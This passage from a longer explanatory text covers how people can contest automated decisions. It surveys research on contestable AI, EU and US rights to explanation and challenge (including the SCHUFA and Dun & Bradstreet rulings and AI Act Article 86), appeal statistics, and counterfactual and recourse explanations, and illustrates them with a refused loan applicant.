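A challenge succeeds only if every step works. Suppose each of the five steps works for 80 percent of the people who reach it. Then only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of applicants with a false record would get it corrected. If the explanation worked for everyone, this would rise to 41 percent, still less than half.

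Keküllüoğlu and colleagues designed a chatbot to guide people through some of the steps of contesting a decision. Their goal is *answerability*, by which they mean explaining decisions and responding to people's reasonable expectations, including compensation for harm. The conversation has three stages. In the first, the chatbot gives reasons for the decision and the person can challenge them. In the second, the person asks for a different decision, and if the organization agrees, the chatbot explains the new one. The third covers remedies, such as money or a promise to change the algorithm.

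In the designers' worked example, Kathryn tells the chatbot that the prescription information is wrong, and it connects her to a human representative. The hospital verifies the error and restarts her treatment. The design is sensible, particularly because the chatbot passes the disputed fact to someone who can check it. But the designers scripted the example, including the hospital's cooperation, and had not yet tried the chatbot with organizations or with people who had suffered real harm.

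### What people can contest

The applicant's complaint is about data, which is the easy case. She could also raise other objections, and different people would have to act on each one.

| What she contests | A possible argument | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| This output | The bank should make an exception, because a relative will guarantee the loan. | The loan officer or a reviewer |
| The data | She made both payments on time. | A clerk and the company that supplied the record |
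| The rule | Counting years in a job is unfair to people who have recently migrated. | The team that designed the score |
| The purpose | The score should predict whether people can repay, not how profitable they are. | The bank's management |
| The use of automation | A person should judge loan applications. | The bank's management or lawmakers |

An ordinary appeals desk can deal with the first two rows, but people often care about the others. Yurrita Semperena (2025) asked 58 people what they would contest about a fictional refusal of a home loan, in a preliminary study for her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. The factors behind the decision and their weights came up in 28 answers, and the use of AI in 10.

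Individual appeals are a weak tool for changing a rule or a purpose. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal*, a study by Schmude, Yurrita, Alfrink and colleagues (2025), observed that appeals mainly serve the person who appeals and can do little when the policy built into a system is itself the problem. If the applicant wins, the bank will correct her file but keep deducting half a point for everyone else's missed payments.

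People can sometimes contest a whole system before it makes any decisions. Between 2015 and 2021, a private company developed an algorithm for Austria's public employment agency that would have scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. Privacy objections put the project on hold in 2021, and the agency never used the algorithm live. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to examine how people without AI expertise decide whether an institution should deploy such a system. The 43 participants, 12 working alone and the rest in eight groups, could choose from 36 short explanations. The groups used these to build a shared understanding and find arguments on both sides. People working alone studied the explanations more closely and did better on the tasks, but missed having anyone to discuss them with.

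That is a reason to let people read on their own before they meet. It isn't evidence about appeals, because the participants were deciding on a policy and none of them had received a score.

### What people want before they object

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what decision subjects need. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Participants read a fictional letter from their own city, which said that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and might fine them up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone and mentioned an AI system, modeled on one that Amsterdam had proposed but not deployed. The researchers then gave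 participants an information sheet about the system.

The participants all wanted to know first why the city had flagged them. The information sheet showed how much each feature added to the risk, such as +3.87 for "street code" and +2.5 for an anonymous report, but this didn't satisfy them. One participant asked which rules they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The numbers showed how the model had ranked the home, but the participant wanted evidence of an offense.

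Participants' grounds for contesting the decision depended on what they thought had happened. Someone who had rented out a home with a license could show the license. Someone who had never rented out the home had a harder task, because they had to prove that no tourists came. Some people began to question the algorithm itself, but only in this second situation. The loan applicant has an easier task because paying on time leaves a record.

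People who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to learn how the system worked, because they couldn't see how it would help their case. Those who knew more also wanted information about the data, so they could raise concerns about privacy and bias. Only people with experience in AI fairness wanted to challenge things like the weights or how the developers had built the model. So if a bank measured demand for technical detail by counting requests, it would find few, but those few might come from the people best able to find a flaw in the rule.

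The interviews also suggest that people contest decisions together. Participants wanted to talk to an official to understand the decision, and generally preferred a human reviewer, who they thought could handle gray areas. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city knew so much more than they did. They thought a group would have a better chance than an individual of discrediting the algorithm, since members could compare cases and spot a repeated error.

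They also resented having to correct the AI's mistakes, which they agreed wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One suggested that the city contact people and discuss the evidence before sending any warning. For the bank, this might mean phoning applicants who would fail only because of a disputed or unconfirmed record, which would have spared this applicant the whole process.

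All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the dispute was imaginary. A few said they would not have looked at the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the algorithm only after reading it. Even fewer people would probably challenge the system itself in real life.

In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) asked participants, most of them without AI expertise, to decide whether to adopt an employment prediction algorithm or a health wristband for older people in care. The researchers answered whatever participants asked and cataloged their questions about the system's data, context, use and specifications. People who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated.

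Participants became more confident after getting answers, but they had trouble judging how well they understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to others. An organization shouldn't assume that a confident applicant is well informed. She may feel she fully understands why she was refused without having asked where the missed payments came from.

### Designing systems that people can dispute

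One of the three AI systems Alfrink worked on in Amsterdam shows how information can fall short. The city's charging stations sometimes charge electric cars faster or slower depending on the supply of solar power. Alfrink's project added an interface that explained the charging speed to drivers. But some of the explanation came at the wrong time and in the wrong form to help drivers plan, and they had little control over the charging station anyway.

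Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature on contestable AI and drew from it a framework of five system features and six practices for the people who develop and run a system. At the bank, the features might look like this:

| Feature | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behavior | The software blocks any refusal that depends on an unconfirmed record. |
| Interactive control over decisions | The officer can correct an entry and rescore the applicant. |
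| Explanations of the system's behavior | The applicant sees her score, the rule and her records. |
| Human review and intervention requests | She can ask a person with authority to look again. |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | A consumer group can run the rule on made-up applicants. |

Before launch, teams should plan safeguards and take an "agonistic" approach to development, which means bringing in people who are likely to disagree and treating their conflict as useful. They should also check quality during development and after deployment, reduce risks in the surrounding setting (for example, by training users), and accept third-party oversight.

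This framework covers more of what people may want to contest than an appeals desk does. A migrant group that disliked the rule's use of years in a job could object while the bank was still designing it, when changing it would take little work. As Yurrita and colleagues point out, the framework's weakness is that it was developed from theoretical work, without asking decision subjects what they need.

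Alfrink used parking enforcement as a test case for contesting AI decisions. Amsterdam and 12 other Dutch municipalities use camera cars that read license plates and check whether drivers have paid or hold a permit. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photos before the city issues a fine. Amsterdam added this human check only after it had begun using the cars, when it became clear that some drivers had good reasons for stopping, such as unloading. It also built a website where drivers can see the photos and object. Without these safeguards, parcel deliverers and parents dropping off children could repeatedly get wrongful fines.

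The website gives drivers the evidence and a way to contest the decision in one place, and the loan applicant needs much the same. Alfrink wanted to know how a city could go further, so he made a video of an imagined camera car designed with the framework and discussed it with civil servants. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the civil servants described obstacles that included limited staff capacity, organizational limits and a shortage of resources. The study helps identify such obstacles, but it can't show that a contestable camera car would issue fewer wrongful fines, because nobody built one.

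The cost of reviewing disputes is a serious problem because cities often adopt AI to save staff time, and a city that spends the savings on reviews loses much of its reason for using the system. Yurrita and colleagues suggest giving reviewers some automated help, and think a city may have to stop using AI if it can't let people be heard. The cheapest remedy is usually to make fewer mistakes, for example by having an inspector check the photos before the city issues a fine.

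### Tools for the people who help

Many people who receive a bad decision seek help from others, such as an advice center or a union. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for social counselors whose clients face decisions by a welfare fraud detection system. The researchers first studied what counselors needed to know, then turned this into requirements, and finally designed and evaluated rough and more polished versions of the interface.

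The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that considered how clients might feel on reading that a computer had flagged them for suspected fraud. The explanations could help counselors find reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client. A conversational format let counselors ask more flexible questions, but human intervention remained crucial.

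Giving technical explanations to counselors seems better than sending them to every applicant. A counselor who sees fifty cases a year can learn to read an attribution and may notice that the same data supplier appears repeatedly. But the study was about designing a usable interface, so we can't tell from it whether counselors who have one get more wrong decisions reversed.

### A habit of organizations

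Hirsbrunner and colleagues think research on contestability focuses too much on the features of particular systems. They treat contestation as a social practice, like quality control or whistleblowing, that an organization builds slowly and can lose. Following the social theorist Theodore Schatzki, they hold that a practice consists of shared know-how, rules, and a sense of what people are aiming at and how they should feel about it.

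At the bank, a clerk needs to know how to recognize "I think you've mixed me up with somebody" as a challenge, even if the applicant never found the appeal form. The rules must give the clerk authority to reopen the file, and the clerk has to see a correction as good work instead of an embarrassment to a colleague. Even a well-designed appeal button won't help much if managers reward clerks for the number of disputes they close each day.

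They also point out that most frameworks start after somebody has decided to build an AI system, which leaves out the option of rejecting it. Outsiders often have little chance to object when a system is bought, especially in security work, where governments keep contracts secret. Even buyers may not know enough to question the vendor.

The argument draws partly on experience in a project to develop AI for police intelligence in Germany, where ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium. The paper acknowledges that researchers have hardly observed how people contest AI systems already in use, so the claim that culture matters more than features remains a plausible hypothesis.

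Hirsbrunner and colleagues have good reason to look beyond the single AI system, because a bank's attitude to complaints will outlast any version of its scoring rule. But a focus on the organisation can easily go too far. Even open-minded clerks can't trace an applicant's missed payments if the bank's database doesn't store who reported them. Alfrink's framework already lists practices alongside features, and the two depend on each other.

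### Feeling fairly treated and getting the loan

An appeal channel might calm people down without correcting anything. A bank that mainly wanted fewer angry customers would have a motive to build one like that.

An experiment in Yurrita Semperena's thesis partly tested this. 267 people recruited online read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The story had 24 versions, which varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked cases where the system had low confidence, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and how Kim could contest the refusal. Kim either had no way to contest it, could add new information for a fresh assessment by the same system (and the same employee, if there was one), or could ask a different person to make a new decision from the original information.

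Participants rated the bank's information as fairer when Kim got an explanation, and rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could contest the refusal. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to how fair the procedure seemed. But a later study in the thesis found that human intervention increased perceived fairness, so the effect may depend on what the human does. In the loan story, the employee checked only some cases.

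Participants also rated whether Kim had a voice and could influence the outcome, on a scale from −3 to 3:

| | No appeal | New information, same system | New reviewer, same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

These results give the worry some support. Nobody in the story appealed, yet the possibility of appealing made the procedure seem fairer. Ratings of overall procedural fairness also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of appeal, though they could lead to different outcomes for the loan applicant. With new information, the same rule would give her 0.3 and she would get the loan. A new reviewer with the old information would see two missed payments and probably refuse her again. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether a channel can correct this kind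 of error.

However, the ratings for voice and influence stayed below zero in every version, so the offer of an appeal hadn't convinced participants that Kim had much power. They were also judging a stranger's case in a study that took about eight minutes. Someone who had appealed and received a form letter might give far lower ratings.

Defenders of appeals can reply that a fair hearing is worth having even when it doesn't change the decision. Yurrita and colleagues cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people's responses to authorities depend strongly on how fair they think the procedure is. An applicant who missed two payments should lose her appeal, but if a reviewer listened to her and gave her honest reasons, she would be right to feel fairly treated. This is a good defence of appeals when the refusal is correct, but it doesn't help an applicant whose record is false, so a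 bank has to show that it can tell correct refusals from mistaken ones.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* holds that a second look counts only if it is "more than theatrical", and calls for public reports on how challenges change outcomes and rules. The choice of figures matters. Suppose three banks each receive 2,000 disputes a year and never change a record that was right:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
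|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which the applicant was right | 1,200 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Records corrected | 60 | 1,080 | 60 |
| Share of disputes that led to a correction | 3% | 54% | 3% |
| Share of rejected disputes in which the applicant was right | 59% | 13% | 0% |

Banks A and C would publish the same success rate, although A ignores nearly everyone with a valid complaint and C helps them all. The figures in the last row show the difference, but a bank can't calculate its figure from its own verdicts. Someone independent would have to recheck a sample of the disputes the bank rejected.

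The reports should also cover files that nobody disputed. If the data feed put another customer's late payments under this applicant's name, the same error has probably affected other people, many of whom will never complain. The bank could search for them as soon as it corrects her record.

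## Legal rights to an explanation and a challenge

Several laws now require institutions to answer people about automated decisions. A bank can ignore a design framework, but if it ignores one of these laws it may face a court order or a fine. The drafters of these laws did not use the word "response-ability", and they mostly had in mind the people being decided about rather than the users of the systems.

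### Seeing the file

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organization whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The organization must also pass on whatever it knows about where the data came from, normally within a month. These rights apply whether or not the organization uses AI or has made a decision about the person.

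This is probably the most useful right in the regulation for the refused loan applicant. The copy would show the two missed payments, and once she knew the source, she would know whom to ask for proof. But she has to request this information, and she may not know that she can.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. People subject to these decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the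 logic involved" under Article 15.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer really weighs each file before refusing, the applicant loses the explanation and the right to contest the decision, even if the score of −0.7 was the main reason for the refusal. She keeps her right to a copy of the file.

### Who made the decision?

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

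If that defense had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. The German court that heard her case recognized that SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the lender's decision, and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends (CJEU, 2023). The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low. The ruling does not settle whether the same applies when lenders give a score some weight but often depart from it.

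OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. By then, SCHUFA said it had already erased the score.

### What a company has to explain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

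An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. When she challenged the refusal, another court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

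The Court of Justice confirmed that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in plain language, even if its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Merely sending a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, doesn't count as an explanation, because most people couldn't understand either.

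The judges also suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could write, "We used your income, your missed payments and your years in the job. With no missed payments, you would have got the loan." This would meet much of what the ruling requires. A bank that mentioned only the income the applicant would have needed would have a weaker case, because she couldn't tell that it had used her payment record.

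A company has no blanket right to refuse an explanation because of trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that particular case. An Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow this.

An ordinary person still can't easily detect an explanation that doesn't match what happened to them, which was one of the Austrian court's worries. CK had received such an explanation. People can complain and have an authority inspect the system, but the Court of Justice ruled on CK's case more than five years after the first court victory, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

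People also use Article 15 for purposes that have little to do with credit. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that planned changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on those changes on October 21. The next step, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, was negotiation with the other EU institutions. In early December 2026, the existing Articles 15 and 22 still apply.

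### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

The EU's AI Act does cover the loan officer's decision. Article 86 applies when an organization makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. Leaseurope, a trade association, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

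artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out the exceptions in full. The article excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person entitled to an explanation under the GDPR has to use the GDPR. A commentary from AlgoSoc therefore argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. That is fair for fully automated refusals, but Article 86 could matter a lot for the many decisions that involve a human at some stage.

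The Act might not cover the bank's rule, though. Its definition of an AI system requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs. If the bank's staff chose the four numbers by hand, the rule probably doesn't meet that definition. The applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR, which applies to spreadsheets as well as neural networks.

The start date is also unclear. Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left that article unchanged. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their makers significantly change the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

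An applicant who asks for an explanation in December 2026 could argue that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 and chose not to. The bank could reply that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, and that its old system is exempt anyway. Both readings are plausible and the question is unsettled, so it would be unwise to tell people that they can already count on this right.

Even when it applies, Article 86 gives people no right to a review. Someone who learns from the explanation that the organization may have broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, recommends official guidelines that link explanations to complaints, so that explanations contain enough for people to recognize a violation. BEUC also wants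 companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly when they refuse to explain.

Some countries have been slow to set up the authorities. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that a year after the deadline for appointing them, only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the European Commission of their official contact points.

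### Refused credit in the United States

American loan applicants have had a right to reasons for a refusal since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The rules under the Act expressly reject "you failed to reach a qualifying score" as a reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it could just write "missed payments".

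A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fits her problem better. If the lender used a report from a credit agency, it must name the agency and tell her she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. The agency must then investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. The applicant doesn't have to prove she paid on time. Verification is the weak point, because an agency may do little more than ask the company that reported the missed payments, and that company can repeat its mistake.

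The table compares these rights with those under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms' decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts.

| Right | Who holds it | What triggers it | What they get | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to data | Anyone whose data an organization holds | A request | A copy of the data and its known source | Reasons for a decision that a person made |
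| GDPR, automated decisions | Subjects of fully automated decisions with serious effects | The decision, and a request for the explanation | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention and a way to contest | Decisions in which a person plays a real part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Subjects of decisions based on high-risk AI | A decision they consider harmful, and a request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Any right to a review |
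| US credit laws | People whom a lender refuses | The refusal, then a dispute | The main reasons, the credit report and an investigation of disputed records | How or why each factor counted |
| DSA | Platform users whose posts or accounts a platform restricts | The restriction, then a complaint | Reasons, a free complaint to the platform and access to an outside body | A binding decision from the outside body |

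### Ordinary users of chatbots

This table doesn't cover the worker with the faulty summary. A summary isn't a decision about the worker, so neither Article 22 nor Article 86 applies, and an authority has no decision to reverse. The worker could use their data rights if the chatbot had made a false claim about them personally, but they can't demand to know why it got a report's main finding wrong.

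This is partly reasonable, because the applicant can't throw away a refusal the way the worker can throw away a summary. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may be able to sue for compensation, but this doesn't oblige the company to help them judge the next answer.

European law gives chatbot users two weaker protections. The AI Act requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. It also requires employers who use AI to promote their staff's *AI literacy*, which is about as close as the law comes to response-ability for users. Employers originally had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support its development, and as FPF points out, they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller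 ones.

The loan officer is also a user. The AI Act's human oversight requirements should help her question a score, but they too will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

### How many people appeal

Companies don't have to publish how many people use Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, so there is no official count. The DSA, however, requires platforms to report complaints. In early 2026, the European Commission counted about 165 million moderation decisions that users had challenged through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. Platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, about 30 percent. Many of the original decisions were automated.

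Far fewer people go to the outside bodies. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. The two rates measure different things, because users who persist after a platform has rejected their complaint probably have stronger cases or stronger feelings, and an outsider judges their cases.

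In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans for older and disabled people paid for mostly by the government, often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyzed the insurers' reports to the government for 2023. Insurers received about 50 million requests and fully or partly denied 3.2 million, or 6.4 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these denials, and 81.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures don't separate decisions made with algorithms from the rest.

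So the right works quite well for people who use it, and nearly nine in ten don't. It is tempting to go further and conclude that about 82 percent of denials were wrong. The figures can't support that, as one can see by following 1,000 denials:

- Patients appeal 117 of them, and the insurer reverses about 96.
- Nobody appeals the other 883, so nobody reviews them.

With the same reversal rate, the share of the 1,000 denials that were wrong could range from 9.6 percent (96 denials), if all 883 unappealed denials were correct, to 97.9 percent (979 denials), if all 883 were wrong. If the unappealed denials were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, the share would be about 46 percent.

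Some denials are more likely to be appealed than others. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs a scan will push harder than one who has doubts, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than the rest. But patients who are very ill or have nobody to help them may give up on strong cases, which would have the opposite effect. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable given what the insurer knew. Nobody appeals a mistaken approval, so appeals provide no information about errors among the roughly 46.6 million approved requests.

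In 2023, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that it had a 90 percent error rate, because more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18. Those reversals are a good reason to investigate the roughly 9,980 denials that weren't appealed, but they can't show how many of those were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide on coverage.

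To estimate the real error rate, an independent reviewer would have to take a random sample of all decisions, including approvals and unappealed denials, and decide each case again. A few hundred files would give a rough estimate. Regulators could require such a review, which would be much more informative than another year of appeal statistics.

### Explanations that tell people their options

If only about one denial in nine leads to an appeal, a better explanation might help by telling people what they can do next. This is part of what Mansi, Karusala and Riedl propose in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025). They want explanations that help people act on an AI system's output and challenge it. They don't use the word "response-ability", but they presented the paper at the 2025 edition of the workshop where Klumbytė and colleagues introduced it in 2023.

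They distinguish two kinds of information. *Legally informative* information describes the relevant laws and rights. *Legally actionable* information is non-legal information that people can use in a legal dispute, as a patient's lawyer might use a doctor's notes in a malpractice suit. In a letter to the loan applicant, "You may dispute this record" would be legally informative, while the dates of the two missed payments and the name of the company that reported them would be legally actionable. She needs both, because a right to dispute a record is of little use if she can't tell which record to dispute.

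Mansi and colleagues also separate three groups of people who need different things:

- *Decision makers*, such as doctors and loan officers, need to know when they are liable and how to argue against a recommendation. A doctor who makes the final decision with a system built by their own hospital may be fully liable for the harm.
- *Decision subjects*, such as patients and applicants, need to know their rights and have something to contest with.
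- *Legal representatives* need evidence about the system that they can understand and use in court. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who struggled to challenge forensic software even when they had its performance evaluations.

In another study they cite, judges who saw counterfactual explanations from a risk assessment tool didn't find them intuitive, and the explanations did little to help them understand a case. This complicates the Court of Justice's suggestion about counterfactuals. A counterfactual about a loan, such as "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan", may be easier to follow than one about a defendant, but courts shouldn't assume that people will understand an explanation because it is legally sufficient.

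Mansi and colleagues have not built the explanations they propose or tested them on anyone. They recommend starting with teams of developers, lawyers and others who study both lawsuits and databases of reported harms. Lawsuits alone would miss too many problems. For example, a widely used model for predicting sepsis in American hospitals performed so badly that its maker withdrew it without any court case.

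Another practical difficulty is that rights differ between countries and change over time, as the AI Act's new dates show, so a letter based on last year's law could mislead people. Motive is a larger problem, as Mansi and colleagues recognize. A company has good reason to give its own staff useful explanations, but much less reason to help customers challenge it. An insurer that saves money when patients don't appeal is unlikely to volunteer a clear guide to appealing.

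So the law would probably have to require it. American credit law already does so to a modest extent. A refusal letter must name the credit agency and tell the applicant that she can dispute its report. Researchers could compare how many false records get corrected when applicants receive a fuller letter instead of the standard one. Counting appeals alone could mislead them, because a clearer letter might also encourage people with hopeless cases to appeal.

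## Acting on an output: recourse, correction and refusal

A clear letter about an applicant's rights is of little use if she can't act on it. Mansi and Riedl argued in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (2023) that developers should judge explanations by the actions they make possible. Like Ehsan and Riedl, they call this quality actionability, not response-ability. In 11 surveys of explainable AI, they found many ways explanations might change what people think, but only seven distinct things people could do inside a system and six outside it.

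### What doctors and teachers would do

To get a fuller list, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose drug dosages for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen whose buttons did nothing and described what they would want to know and what they would do next.

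The interviews produced 12 categories of information:

| Theme | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|
| The output | Which of the person's data affected it, and what different data would have led to |
| How people built the model | Its algorithm and accuracy, its developers' assumptions about users, and where its data came from |
| The user's surroundings | What trusted references say, how qualified the people involved are, what other users did, and who else has a part in the decision |
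| Accountability | How to get help, and what could happen to the user and to others, such as patients or students |

Participants mentioned trusted references most often. Doctors wanted practice guidelines and the research database PubMed alongside the AI's recommendation, and one teacher liked being able to compare a student's skills with the state average. One teacher who saw an accuracy of 95 percent wondered whether the people in the other 5 percent would "know how to correct it".

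The researchers also listed 60 types of action, which they divided into three kinds:

- *Mental state actions* (30 types) are changes in what people think, feel or decide, such as noticing another treatment or losing trust in the system.
- *AI interactions* (13 types) take place within the system, such as correcting data or editing a response.
- *External actions* (17 types) take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or giving up on the system.

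Mental state actions made up 2,190 of the 2,660 actions the researchers counted, or 82 percent. One doctor said that seeing the model's variables would make them trust it more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

The doctor has a point, since some changes of mind matter a great deal. A doctor can't prescribe a treatment that hasn't occurred to them. But if developers count greater trust as an action, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer will score well. Actions inside and outside the system are safer measures. The 82 percent may also reflect the interviews more than it reflects hospitals and schools, since people thinking aloud in front of a screen that doesn't work can do little else.

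Mansi and colleagues noticed that participants saw the model, its explanation and the buttons around it, including a "contact us" button, as parts of one AI system. When users complain that a system doesn't fit their work, developers may therefore adjust the model even though the users wanted something else, such as a phone number to call.

### The smallest change that gets the loan

All of these participants were users. For decision subjects, researchers have focused on a narrower kind of action, changing the inputs to get a different decision.

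The work began with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They proposed telling a refused loan applicant, for example, that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to reveal its model.

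To find a counterfactual explanation, a computer leaves the model as it is and searches for new inputs x′ that minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's real inputs, f(x′) is the score for the new inputs and y′ is the score she needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the computer raises λ until the new score is close enough to it. The second term, d, is the distance between the new inputs and the real ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

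The refused loan applicant needs 0.7 more points. If her missed payments stay the same, she could get them by earning 17,500 more or by staying in her job for seven more years. Suppose the typical deviation among the bank's applicants is 10,000 for income and 3 years for time in a job. Dividing each change by its typical deviation gives distances of 1.75 for income and 2.33 for time in a job, so the bank would recommend the smaller change and tell her to earn more. A second lender with the same rule, but typical deviations of 8,000 and 4 years, would get 2.19 and 1.75 and tell her to stay in her job.

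In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticize this way of comparing inputs because the spread of the data doesn't show how hard a change is for a particular person. The formula also fails for missed payments if more than half of the bank's applicants have none, because it divides by the typical deviation, which is then 0. Somebody at the bank would have to choose another number, and that choice could determine whether the applicant hears about her missed payments.

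*Recourse* is a change that a decision subject can make to obtain a different decision from the same system. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined the search for it as

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a stands for the changes, and A(x) is the set of changes possible for this person. For example, she can gain a doctorate, but she can't lose one or become younger. If no change in A(x) leads to approval, the computer can prove that she has no recourse.

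For the loan, the condition is 0.04 × extra income in thousands + 0.1 × extra years ≥ 0.7. Suppose the applicant rates the burden of earning each extra thousand at 2 and of waiting each extra year at 4. She could meet the condition by earning an extra 17.5 thousand, a total burden of 35, or by waiting 7 years, a total burden of 28, so she should wait. If she needs the money soon and rates each year's wait at 6, the burden of waiting rises to 42 and she should look for more income. The bank can't determine these ratings from her file.

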